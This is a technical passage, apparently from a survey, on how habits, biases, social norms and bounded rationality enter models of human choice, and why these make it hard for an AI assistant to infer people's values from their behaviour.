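The drop from 70% to 58% suggests that about one in six of those who waited in the basic task had not fully taken in what waiting cost them. An observer inferring values from such behaviour would overestimate how much people cared about rules if they attributed all the waiting to respect for rules.

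Gächter and colleagues then asked what people expected others to do and to approve of, and how their own compliance would depend on this. Some people follow the rule regardless of what others do or think. The student newspaper The Boar puts the share who always follow it at a quarter (*One in four people will always follow rules*, 2025). Others comply only if enough people do the same or would disapprove of a violation. In later experiments, seeing others break the rule made people moderately more likely to break it. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues also found that examples of rule-breaking led to more of it (*Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, 2025). Compliance rose when Gächter and colleagues added penalties, or consequences for other people, but most of it did not depend on either.

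These results are strong evidence against a pressure term that depends entirely on being watched, but they do not settle which of the other entry points is right. The people who adjusted to what others did can't have been acting purely from habit, and the reminder about earnings would have had little effect if the rule had removed jumping the light from consideration. Any of these explanations could still be true of the people who always complied.

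The experimenter stated the rule, so some participants may have waited because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman offers a more generous interpretation, that people act partly because they sincerely believe rules are legitimate. Either way, a decision that takes about twenty seconds is weak evidence about whether someone would follow an office norm that cost them hundreds of pounds a year in parking.

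### Norms as part of the reward

A norm could instead enter the reward function, making the commuter's reward for each trip *r(s, a)* + λN(s, a). For a single choice, this can give exactly the same probabilities as a pressure term. At β = 5, for example, adding 0.2 to the value of driving has the same effect as a pressure of 1.

The two accounts give different predictions when β changes. If the commuter chooses more carefully and β rises to 10, the probability of driving is 0.04 under a fixed pressure of 1. It is 0.11 if the commuter values conformity at 0.2, because more careful choice also serves that goal.

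A norm in the reward gives people a reason to plan around it, but a pressure term on the daily choice doesn't, and neither does a bias term. Suppose the commuter is thinking of buying a bicycle and expects disapproval to lower their reward by 0.05 every morning they ride it. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted loss is 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, which could easily put them off buying one.

People seem to avoid situations in which a norm applies. In an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, which Krupka and Weber later reanalysed, dictators could leave with the full $10 without the recipient ever learning about the game. Most did, and average sharing fell by about half. Raters gave leaving a score of −0.07, compared with about −0.8 for staying and keeping everything. In a similar experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes, about a third of people left with $9 when they could have stayed and kept $10.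 Leaving looks like planning around the norm, but a pressure term could also explain it if people also judge the act of leaving.

Other people's choices may also change the values a person has learned. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared three accounts of imitation. In "decision biasing", watching someone choose temporarily pulls the observer's next choice in the same direction, much as a pressure term would. In "model-based imitation", the observer infers what the other person values and uses that as a guide. In "value shaping", seeing someone take action *d* directly raises the observer's own value for it:

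Q(d) ← Q(d) + α_i · [1 − Q(d)]

This is the update for a cached value after a reward of 1, with a separate learning rate α_i for imitation.

In the first two experiments, 24 and 44 people repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won points more often. Between their own choices, they saw choices they thought another participant had made, but not the results. A computer made these choices, picking the better symbol 80% of the time when playing a skilled demonstrator and 20% when playing an unskilled one. Value shaping best explained how people responded to the skilled demonstrator, but a model that ignored the demonstrator fitted best with the unskilled one. A third experiment with 302 people again favoured value shaping.

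The clearest evidence against decision biasing came from trials in which people made two choices in a row after watching the demonstrator. Imitation faded less by the second choice than the biasing models predicted.

If value shaping applied to the commuter with α_i = 0.1, each sighting of a colleague driving would raise the value of driving from its starting point of 0.4. After eleven sightings it would exceed the 0.8 for cycling. An observer who subtracted a pressure term from the commuter's choices would then miss most of the influence, because it would already be part of what the commuter seems to want. (Whether such a value is really the commuter's own is a separate question.)

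The experiment is better evidence about learning from others than about social pressure. A skilled demonstrator's choices carry information about which symbol is rewarded, and people sensibly ignored the unskilled demonstrator. A colleague's joke about cycling helmets may affect how someone chooses to travel even though it contains no information about the best way to do so.

### Options that a norm removes

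Some norms may keep a person from considering an option at all. Let *C(s)* be the set of actions the person considers in state *s*. Softmax then applies only within that set, and every other action has probability 0. If a norm keeps the commuter from considering cycling to this office, then at β = 5 they take the bus on 73% of mornings and drive on 27%. An observer who assumes that the commuter considered cycling will conclude that they hate it.

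Hoeft and colleagues (2025) argue that, at least when the stakes are low, legal norms simplify a decision instead of adding considerations to it. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that without a legal norm people might weigh all their reasons, as economists imagine, but that a norm gives them a reason to set some aside. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) ask why societies would want rules without exceptions when judging each case separately could give better results. They suggest that such rules help to manage ambiguity, because it is often unclear whether someone who fails to cooperate has a good reason.

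Removing the option entirely has the same flaw as perfect rationality, since a single bicycle trip would have a likelihood of zero. A more realistic version gives the person some chance of considering the option. If the commuter thinks of cycling on one morning in five, they cycle on about 13% of mornings. Better cycle lanes could raise this to at most 20%, unless they also made the commuter think of cycling more often. A pressure term has no such limit, so large changes in an option's advantages or drawbacks are a good way to tell the two apart.

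### The theory of appropriateness

The combined human policy assumes that people have values which they compare at least some of the time. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose an account of human behaviour that doesn't need this assumption. They model a person's mind as something like a large language model trained on the culture around it. The person's observations, memories and current thoughts form a context *z*, and the person acts by completing the pattern:

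a ~ p(· | z)

which means that the action is a random draw from the continuations that the network *p* considers likely. In effect, the person works out what someone like them does in a situation like this.

In one of their examples, Alice sees an apple and a banana, and remembers that she is hungry and likes apples. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect and come to mind in many more situations. Alice can make all these choices without assigning a number to either fruit.

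On this theory, a behaviour is normative when a widely shared pattern of approval or disapproval encourages it. When someone frowns at the commuter's bicycle, the frown becomes part of the context that the commuter and any onlookers will use to predict what people do here, rather than a negative reward. People can state some norms as rules, such as laws, and retrieve them from memory. Other norms, such as how close to stand to a stranger, become part of the network through repetition, so people follow them automatically and often can't explain them.

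The 2026 paper extends the theory to rationality. It describes listing the options, predicting their consequences and choosing the best as a procedure that people learn and some communities enforce. A manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble for it. Leibo and colleagues contrast this with expert bow makers among the Hadza of Tanzania, who make effective hunting bows without knowing some of the design trade-offs. Many justified their design choices by saying that this was how the Hadza did it.

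Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory should be preferred as simpler because it uses a single mechanism to explain everything that utility theories explain. They say that pattern completion can also account for the effect of incentives on people. They criticise inverse reinforcement learning for assuming a fixed reward function, which makes it hard to describe someone who used to like rock music and now prefers electronic music.

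A utility-based modeller could reply that the two theories are harder to tell apart than this suggests. If a pattern-completion network gives every action a nonzero probability, softmax with β = 0 and n(a) = log p(a | z) reproduces those probabilities exactly. The combined human policy could also use the network as its habit policy π0 and keep deliberate choice for the rest. The criticism about changing tastes applies only to the simplest models, because a reward function can depend on a state that includes what the person has heard and enjoyed before.

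The claim that pattern completion is simple is also doubtful. It is one mechanism, but the network has an enormous number of parameters, and the modeller must supply training data instead of a utility function. Krupka and Weber's model has two parameters and gives the price of complying with a norm in dollars. It may be wrong about how people think, but it predicts how many will stop complying if the price rises. Pattern completion is compatible with almost any result until someone specifies the network.

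The theory would be easier to test if its supporters used a particular language model to predict in advance how many people would wait at Gächter and colleagues' traffic light as the cost of waiting rose. The utility model predicts a smooth decline, whose steepness researchers can estimate at a few costs and check at others. If the language model better predicted behaviour at new costs and under new rules, there would be good reason to take the theory seriously as an account of human choice. An AI assistant would still have no reward function to serve, a consequence Leibo and colleagues accept. In the 2024 paper they argue that societies work despite lasting disagreements about goals, and that an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting instead of looking for one underlying objective.

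## Combining the components into one human policy

A commuter who sometimes drives out of habit and sometimes compares the options needs a rule for how the two fit together. The simplest rule is a weighted average:

π(a | s) = ν · π0(a | s) + (1 − ν) · exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The person follows the habit policy with probability ν and otherwise makes a softmax choice. Heitzig and Potham (2025) use this mixture as the second of three equations.

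### The three equations

In their model, a goal *g* is a set of states the person wants to reach, such as every state in which the commuter is at a meeting by nine. The reward U(s′, g) is 1 when the person reaches one of these states and 0 otherwise. Heitzig and Potham require that no state in *g* leads to another, so the person can receive the reward only once. An action's value is then the probability that it leads to the goal, discounted for delay. Because the person's goal is unknown, the AI system computes a separate policy for each possible goal.

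The first equation gives the action values. Let *o* stand for what other people do and *c* for what the AI system does:

Q(s, g, a) = Σ μ(o | s, g) · min E[U(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

The E averages over the possible next states. The "min" then picks the AI action *c* that is worst for the person among those the system has not committed to avoiding. Finally, the sum averages over μ, the person's beliefs about what others will do.

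Suppose the commuter has an electric bicycle that a household AI system may or may not charge overnight. The chance of reaching the meeting on time is 0.8 by charged bicycle, 0.3 by uncharged bicycle, 0.6 by bus and 0.4 by car. If the system has not committed to charging the bicycle, cycling has a value of 0.3 in the model, and softmax with β = 5 gives it a probability of only 0.14. Once the system commits, the value rises to 0.8 and the probability to 0.67.

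Heitzig and Potham say they included the worst case to give the AI system a reason to make commitments, rather than for realism. Under this equation, a commitment can only raise the values that guide people's choices. Anyone using the model to infer values should take the "min" out. For example, a commuter whose bicycle has been charged every night for a year will expect it to be charged tonight, and will cycle on two mornings in three. An observer who kept the worst case would expect the commuter to cycle on only one morning in seven, and would have to assume an extra love of cycling to explain the difference.

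The equation is even more pessimistic because the "min" is inside the average over other people's behaviour, so the imagined AI system can pick a different worst action for each thing others might do.

The second equation is the mixture, in which ν, π0 and β can all depend on both the state and the goal. The commuter might have a strong driving habit for getting to work and none for getting to the shops, and ν might rise when they are late. The third equation gives the value of being in a state:

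V(s, g) = Σ π(a | s, g) · Q(s, g, a)

This is an average over what the person will actually do, including habits and mistakes. With the mixture probabilities worked out below, tomorrow's choice between the three modes is worth 0.60 to the commuter, compared with 0.72 for a softmax chooser without habits and 0.8 for a perfect chooser. The person in this model therefore foresees their own habits. A commuter who expects to keep driving anyway has little reason to buy a bicycle. An observer who assumed that the commuter would choose perfectly from tomorrow onwards would mistake the decision not to buy one for a lack of interest in cycling.

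The equations are circular, because V depends on π, π depends on Q, and Q depends on V. If the person can never return to an earlier state, we can solve the equations backwards from the end, and there is only one solution. Otherwise there may be several. Heitzig and Potham give an example with no habits, in which a person can stay in a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step or leave for good for a place that gives no reward. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.2, three different probabilities of staying satisfy the equations: 0.63, 0.93 and almost exactly 1. At the lowest, the person takes little care to stay, because they expect to leave by mistake before long and staying is therefore not worth much. At the highest, they expect to stay for a long time, which makes staying valuable and mistakes rare. The reward function and β are the same in all three cases, so an observer who knew both still wouldn't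 know which behaviour to expect.

### Where norms enter

Norms enter the model through the beliefs μ and the habit policy π0. Heitzig and Potham illustrate both with the norm of driving on the right. On a busy road, a driver expects others to keep right, so driving on the left has a very low value. On a road that is empty except for one AI-controlled car that has not committed to either side, the worst case is a collision whichever side the driver picks, so both sides have the same value. A driver without habits would choose each side half the time. If the driver acts from habit with probability ν = 0.4, and always keeps right when doing so, the probability of keeping right is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

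These are two of the five entry points from the previous section. The model has no term for social pressure, and norms can't remove options from it. Its goals are sets of states, so complying with a norm for its own sake counts only if it is part of a goal. A commuter who deliberately drives because colleagues would laugh at a bicycle doesn't fit easily into this model. Treating the driving as a habit would be wrong, because the commuter would start cycling as soon as the colleagues would no longer laugh.

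### What changed in August 2026

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham no longer build the mixture into the theory. The main equations now accept any human policy that depends on a person's goals, and the habit-and-softmax mixture appears in an appendix as an example of what the AI system "might" or "could" assume. The equations also no longer include the worst-case "min". To work out how the system would behave in simple situations, they mostly assume that people follow softmax choice or pick the wrong action with a fixed probability.

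This makes the human model easy to replace with any policy from the earlier sections. It also means that neither paper offers much support for the mixture as a description of people. The implementation in the 2025 paper's supplement sets π0 to a uniform distribution, which reduces the mixture to the lapse model, so the simulated person has no habits.

### The commuter under the mixture

Let ν = 0.4, and let the commuter's habit policy be 0.05 for cycling, 0.05 for the bus and 0.90 for driving. With the softmax probabilities at β = 5, the mixture gives

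cycle: 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.665 = 0.42
bus: 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.245 = 0.17
drive: 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.090 = 0.41

The commuter now drives on about two mornings in five even though driving is their worst option. Softmax alone could not produce this rate, even with a lower β. At β = 0 it gives driving a probability of only one third, and it never makes driving more likely than taking the bus.

The mixture also gives the probability that an observed action came from habit. This is 0.36/0.41, or 87%, for a morning of driving and 5% for a morning of cycling. An observer who knows the habit policy therefore learns much more about the commuter's values from the mornings when they cycle. A morning of driving favours the rival reward function, which swaps the values of cycling and driving, by only 1.8 to 1, compared with 7.4 to 1 under softmax alone.

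### The product form

The other common way of combining habit and value is to multiply them:

P(a | s) = π0(a | s) · exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ π0(b | s) · exp(βQ(s, b))

For the commuter, the weights are 0.05 × 54.6 = 2.73 for cycling, 0.05 × 20.1 = 1.00 for the bus and 0.90 × 7.39 = 6.65 for driving. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.26, 0.10 and 0.64.

The mixture treats each morning as either habitual or deliberate, while the product form combines habit and deliberation in every choice. In the product form, the person starts from the habit policy and shifts probability towards better actions, with a penalty for the shift.

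Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derived this trade-off from axioms about how the cost of making a decision should relate to the information it takes. They measure the cost by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the policy *p* that the person ends up with and the default they started from:

KL(p ‖ π0) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / π0(a))

This is zero when the two are identical and grows as *p* puts more probability on actions that are rare under π0. The person then chooses *p* to maximise

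Σ p(a)Q(a) − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ π0)

A full derivation appears in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), which uses the result in a model of AI assistance. One adds a term λ(Σ p(a) − 1), to make the probabilities add up to 1, and sets the derivative for each action to zero:

Q(a) − (1/β) · [log(p(a)/π0(a)) + 1] − λ = 0

Rearranging shows that p(a) is proportional to π0(a) · exp(βQ(a)), which is the product form. The maximum is unique because the KL divergence is strictly convex.

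The table shows the trade-off for the commuter at β = 5.

| Policy | Average Q | Cost of departing from habit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the habit | 0.430 | 0 | 0.430 |
| Product form | 0.524 | 0.056 | 0.468 |
| Mixture, ν = 0.4 | 0.601 | 0.154 | 0.447 |
| Softmax | 0.715 | 0.381 | 0.334 |
| Always cycle | 0.800 | 0.599 | 0.201 |

Cycling every day would be best if deciding to do it took no effort. Given that effort, cycling every day is worse than keeping the habit, and the commuter does best by cycling about one morning in four.

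A person can follow this policy without calculating a KL divergence. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes a person who samples options at random until their resources run out, and explains that this person only appears to an observer to be trading value against information. In one search that gives exactly the product form, the commuter thinks of an option with probability given by the habit policy, then accepts it with probability exp(β(Q − 0.8)), where 0.8 is the value of the best option. The acceptance probability is 1 for cycling, 0.37 for the bus and 0.14 for driving. If they reject the option, they think again. The commuter needs about five attempts on average, and most often ends up driving because driving comes to mind much more often than the other options.

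The product form reduces to ordinary softmax when the habit policy is uniform. In general, it is softmax with a bias term b(a) = log π0(a), so the earlier section on bias terms applies, including the point that biases lose influence as the stakes rise. The commuter's habit, for example, gives driving a bias of log(0.90/0.05) = 2.9 over each of the other options.

For sequences of choices, *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) limits how many bits of information a person can use to depart from their default in each state. A person allowed no bits follows the default exactly, and one with no limit chooses perfectly. Tomorrow's choice is then worth (1/β) · log Σ π0(a) · exp(βQ(a)) to the commuter, which is 0.47, the net value in the table.

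The same penalty can apply to planning itself. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) adds up the KL divergences between a plan and a default policy over the states a person thinks through in advance. The person can keep this total low by departing from the default only in a few important places. The commuter might decide to turn left at the dangerous junction and leave the rest of the route to habit.

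If the penalty for departing from the default reflects real mental work, larger departures should take longer. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into a model in which the KL divergence in each state determines the reaction time there. Under the mixture, by contrast, responses to the same situation should be quick on habitual mornings and slow on deliberate ones. Response times could therefore help distinguish the two forms when the choices alone do not.

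### When driving becomes a disaster

The two forms differ most when the habitual action becomes much worse. The table shows the probability that the commuter drives as the value of driving falls and everything else stays the same.

| Value of driving | Softmax | Mixture | Product form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| −1 | 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.002 |

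With these parameters, habit has more influence under the product form when the stakes are low and more under the mixture when they are high. Under the mixture, the probability of driving never falls below νπ0(drive) = 0.36, however bad driving becomes, while the product form has no such minimum.

If a flood has washed away the road to the office, the mixture predicts that the commuter will still set off by car on more than a third of mornings, which is absurd if the commuter knows about the flood. Letting ν fall when something is seriously wrong would fix this, but setting ν would then require evaluating the consequences of driving, and the habit was supposed to operate without considering them.

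The product form has the opposite problem, because it assumes that the current value of driving affects every choice, even when the commuter is half asleep. It therefore predicts almost no serious slips, such as driving towards the office on the day of a job interview somewhere else. Hardwick and colleagues' well-practised participants made slips of this kind when rushed, and a mixture whose ν depends on the time available describes them naturally. The product form could also produce them if β fell under time pressure, but it would then predict that people in a hurry make more errors of every kind, with more habitual errors being more common.

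Rare actions also cause trouble for the product form. If the commuter has never taken the bus and π0 gives it a probability of exactly zero, the product is also zero, so the commuter will not take the bus even if it is the only way to get to work. In the mixture, the bus still has its softmax probability times 1 − ν. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) traces the problem to the KL divergence, which is infinite for any policy that uses an action the default rules out. Two such policies therefore get the same infinite penalty even if one is much closer to the default. The paper proposes the Wasserstein distance instead, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far. For a commuter who always drives, switching to a taxi might then carry a smaller penalty than switching to a bicycle. The modeller would have to decide how similar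 the actions are, much as LESS requires a measure of similarity between movements.

A modeller can avoid the zeros more simply by giving every action at least a small probability under π0. The size of that probability still matters, because the odds of taking the bus are proportional to it.

### Predicting human play in chess, Go and Diplomacy

The best large-scale evidence for something like the product form comes from games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started from neural networks trained to imitate human players. Such networks predict people's moves well but play worse than the people they imitate, especially when those people are strong. Programs that search for the best move have the opposite weakness, because they play very well but often not in a human way. Jacob and colleagues combined the two by choosing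 a policy π to maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where τ, the "anchor policy", is the imitation network's prediction. This is the same objective as before, with τ as the default and λ = 1/β.

The chess and Go experiments used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on moves that look good or that the anchor policy favours. This search approximately maximises an objective with the two policies in the KL divergence swapped, so its result is related to the product form but not identical to it. Each chess network learned from about 10 million online games by players of similar strength, and the Go network learned from about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each method's top choice matched the human's move.

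| Players predicted | Imitation alone | With search, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated around 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated around 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated around 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains are small, and for the weakest chess players some of the improvement could come from choosing the best of five settings. But search helped more with stronger players, and their best setting stayed less close to the anchor, as one would expect if they calculate more and rely less on their first impression. Predictions got worse when the search moved too far from the anchor, and accuracy for the weakest players fell to 47.4%. Many settings improved both prediction and play, and some won more than 90% of games against the imitation network while still predicting people better.

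Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once, so each player's best move depends on what the others will do. Jacob and colleagues used the version in which players can't talk to each other. They developed piKL-hedge, an algorithm in which each simulated player repeatedly adjusts to the others while incurring a penalty for departing from the anchor. Over many rounds, each player's policy approaches the product of the anchor and exp(value/λ). With a uniform anchor, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone makes softmax choices and correctly expects everyone else to do so.

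The researchers tested how well the algorithm predicted moves in 226 human games. At λ = 0.1, it was about as accurate as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against copies of that network. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted people about 6% better. Two programs whose final training was reinforcement learning without a human anchor matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders. Unlike in chess and Go, the product form did not clearly predict people better than imitation alone.

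These results show that a human default combined with calculation describes skilled players better than calculation alone. They are weaker evidence that people combine habit and deliberation by multiplication. The human default isn't pure habit, because the network learned it from moves that players had thought about. Jacob and colleagues compared their method with imitation and other kinds of search, but not with a mixture fitted to the same games. They also assumed that every player wanted a good result, so their method never had to infer a goal.

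In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) infer the same kind of model from behaviour. Their framework includes a planner whose parameters are the reward function, the discount factor, beliefs about how the world works, a default policy and the penalty for departing from it. The analyst fixes some of these and estimates the others. For the commuter, one could fix the reward function and estimate the strength of the driving habit, or fix the habit and infer what the commuter wants.

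Jarrett and colleagues also separate how a person chooses from how they form beliefs, and apply a penalty to each. A commuter might cling to the belief that the bus is always late just as they cling to driving, and modelling this would need a default over beliefs, separate from the one over actions.

### Choosing a whole routine

Habit and deliberate choice can also operate at different levels. In Cundy and Filan's model, a person makes softmax choices among single actions and ready-made routines that run for several steps once started. Someone crossing a city might choose between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked before, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. The person chooses deliberately, but only from options limited by past experience, whereas in the mixture a habit determines the action itself.

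The observer sees only the individual actions and has to consider every way of dividing them into routines. If a taxi driver reaches a passenger by driving to the driver's own office and then heading west, the drive to the office may be a familiar routine and the move west a single step. An observer who considers only single steps may conclude that the driver likes the streets along the way.

Cundy and Filan simulated this with a taxi on a five-by-five grid, where the taxi could enter up to five unknown cells without penalty, giving about 6.7 million possible reward functions. Including routines kept the inference accurate where the standard method failed. It also greatly improved predictions of players' goals in Wikispeedia, a game in which people follow links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. However, the inference is difficult to compute because the number of ways to divide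 up a record can grow exponentially with its length.

### Overriding system 1 at a cost

The habit policy so far has not had any aims of its own. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives the automatic part of the mind a reward function r₁ and the deliberate part another, r₂. System 1 proposes the action it prefers, a*, and system 2 can override it at a cost. The person chooses the action that maximises

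V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ · [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

The bracket is how much system 1 loses by the override, and ψ is the cost of self-control per unit of that loss.

In Peysakhovich's example, someone on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie.

| | System 1 reward | System 2 reward | Value after the cost of self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Kale | 0 | 1 | 1 − ψ |

The person chooses kale if 1 − ψ is at least −1, which means ψ is at most 2. Now suppose they choose today but eat the snack tomorrow. System 1 discounts the delay by γ₁ and system 2 by γ₂, where γ₁ is smaller because system 1 is more impatient. The donut is now worth −γ₂ and the kale γ₂ − ψγ₁, so the person chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, this threshold is 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 will therefore choose a donut for today but kale for tomorrow.

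This resembles the product form more than the mixture. If the person chooses by softmax over V, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βr₂(a)) · exp(βψr₁(a)), because r₁(a*) is the same for every action and cancels out. The second factor acts as a habit policy, which gets stronger as ψ increases. It is based on system 1's values, just as the habit policy in the cached-value account is based on past rewards.

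When a person has several choices to make, the cost depends on what system 1 expects to happen later. A "naive" system 1 assumes that it will get its way from the next step onwards, while a "sophisticated" one knows what the person will do. Suppose the person can turn back now or keep walking to the bakery, where they can still refuse a donut. Let ψ = 0.5, so that they would refuse it. With a naive system 1, refusing at the counter costs 0.5, which is 0.495 when discounted to the present. Turning back now costs only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, because system 1 cares less about a donut that is still a step away, so the person turns back. A sophisticated system 1 knows that it won't get the donut anyway, so it loses nothing if the person turns back now.

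If system 1 is naive, one can calculate the best policy by subtracting the cost from system 2's reward at each step and solving an ordinary Bellman equation. If system 1 is sophisticated, the person maximises V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the two systems' total discounted rewards. No single Bellman equation describes this sum because the systems have different discount factors, so Peysakhovich's algorithm keeps a separate table of values for each system and chooses the action with the highest combined value in each state.

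### The donut and kale grid world

Peysakhovich put the two snacks on a grid where a simulated person could move in four directions until they reached one of them. The rewards were those in the table, with γ₁ = 0.6, γ₂ = 0.99 and a cost of self-control of ψ = 5. With these values, the person can't resist a donut right in front of them. If both snacks were *k* steps away, the person would choose kale only if ψ were below 2 × (0.99/0.6)^k. This threshold is 3.3 for one step and 5.4 for two, so the person has to decide in favour of kale at least two steps ahead.

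From the corner, system 1 alone would walk to the donut, and system 2 alone would take the shortest path to the kale. The simulated people took a longer route to the kale. They passed one step clear of the donut when system 1 was sophisticated and kept much further away when it was naive.

To test inference, Peysakhovich generated 50 random paths for each kind of person, starting from anywhere on the grid except the two snacks. The simulated people made softmax choices with very little noise (β = 100 in the notation used here). He then fitted three models to each set of paths by maximum likelihood: a rational model with a single reward function, a naive two-system model and a sophisticated one. He gave all three models the true discount factors and repeated the procedure 16 times.

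| Model used by the observer | Paths from naive people | Paths from sophisticated people |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Wrong: the person likes donuts | Wrong: the person likes donuts |
| Naive two-system | Correct: only system 1 likes donuts | Wrong |
| Sophisticated two-system | Correct order of preferences | Correct: only system 1 likes donuts |

The rational model went wrong because it had only one reward function, so it had to treat the donut as rewarding when people who started close to it ate it. An assistant relying on this model would bring a donut to someone whose system 2 preference is to have nothing. More data would not have helped, since the model could not represent a person who eats donuts and wishes they didn't.

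The table also shows that having two systems in the model is not enough. The naive model failed on sophisticated people, although it differs from the sophisticated model only in what system 1 expects about the future. Peysakhovich considers the naive version more psychologically plausible but leaves the question open. The sophisticated model looks like the safer choice because it got the order of preferences right for both kinds of person, though the test used only one grid and one set of parameters.

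These results come from simulated people who followed one of the fitted models exactly. Even then, the models were hard to fit. Methods that improve the parameters in small steps got stuck on poor answers, so Peysakhovich had to use differential evolution, a slower method that tries many sets of parameters at once. The conclusion that the donut is bad for the person also depends on his assumption that system 2's reward function represents what the person really wants.

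### Adding bias and social pressure

In the mixture, bias terms and social pressure belong in the deliberate part. This gives the full combined human policy:

π(a | s) = ν · π0(a | s) + (1 − ν) · exp(βQ(s, a) + b(a) + n(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b′) + b(b′) + n(b′))

Here b′ runs over all the available actions. In the product form, the same terms go into the exponent:

P(a | s) ∝ π0(a | s) · exp(βQ(s, a) + b(a) + n(a))

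Suppose the commuter's colleagues exert a pressure of 1 towards driving, and the commuter also has a bias of 1 towards driving. The pressure and the bias are both zero for the other options.

| Human policy | Cycle | Bus | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Mixture with pressure | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Mixture with pressure and bias | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Product form | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
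| Product form with pressure | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Product form with pressure and bias | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

In the mixture, pressure can influence only the 60% of mornings on which the commuter makes a deliberate choice, so the probability of driving stays between 0.36 and 0.96 however strong the pressure is. In the product form, strong enough pressure can overcome any habit immediately.

Social pressure can enter Peysakhovich's model in three places. Suppose colleagues are all eating donuts. If this makes the donut more tempting, raising its system 1 reward from 1 to 1.5, the threshold below which the person chooses kale falls from ψ = 2 to ψ = 2/1.5 = 1.33. If the person instead values joining in, and the donut's system 2 reward rises from −1 to −0.5, the threshold falls to 1.5. The pressure could also enter the choice rule, where it gives the person no reason to avoid the kitchen.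 With ψ = 1 and β = 2, a pressure of 1 towards the donut lowers the probability of choosing kale from 0.88 to 0.73.

A modeller who includes every term has to avoid counting the same norm more than once. The commuter may have started driving because colleagues did, and that habit is now part of π0. The commuter may also expect drivers not to give way to bicycles, and this expectation already lowers Q for cycling through μ. The pressure term should cover only social influences that π0 and Q leave out, such as this morning's jokes about helmets.

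## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about each component

Under the mixture, the commuter cycles on 42% of mornings, takes the bus on 17% and drives on 41%. Suppose an observer has an accurate record of these frequencies but assumes softmax choice with β = 5 and no habits. Under softmax, the logarithm of the odds between two options is β times the difference in their values, so the observer calculates

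Q(drive) − Q(bus) = log(0.41/0.17) / 5 = 0.18

In fact the commuter values driving 0.2 less than the bus. The same method assigns almost equal values to cycling and driving, although the commuter values cycling twice as much as driving. The observer can't notice the mistake, because the softmax model fits all three frequencies exactly.

Softmax with a known β would have fitted any other frequencies too, because three frequencies that add up to 1 contain two independent numbers and the model has two unknowns, the differences in value between the options. The full combined policy has ten unknowns: two differences in value, β, the habit weight ν, two numbers for the habit policy, two for the bias terms and two for social pressure. All five accounts in the table give the frequencies above. Each list is in the order cycle, bus, drive, and β = 5 throughout.

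| Account of the commuter | Values | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Driving habit (the true one) | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | ν = 0.4, π0 = 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |
| Softmax alone | 0.80, 0.62, 0.80 | none |
| Bias towards driving | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | b = −0.1, 0, 1.9 |
| Cycling habit | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | ν = 0.5, π0 = 0.75, 0.09, 0.16 |
| Habit alone | anything | ν = 1, π0 = 0.42, 0.17, 0.41 |

An assistant that believed the commuter drove out of habit would help them to cycle more, and one that believed they cycled out of habit would help them to drive more. Another ten years of observation would make the frequencies more precise without favouring either account, because, by Bayes' rule, two explanations that give the same probability to everything observed keep their original odds. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that this is harmless for physical theories, because either will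 do for making predictions. But an assistant has to act on what the commuter wants, so it needs to know which account is right.

### The scale of value

The observer also had to assume that β was 5, because choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward. The commuter would make the same choices with the same probabilities if they cared five times as much about the journey and chose with five times as much noise.

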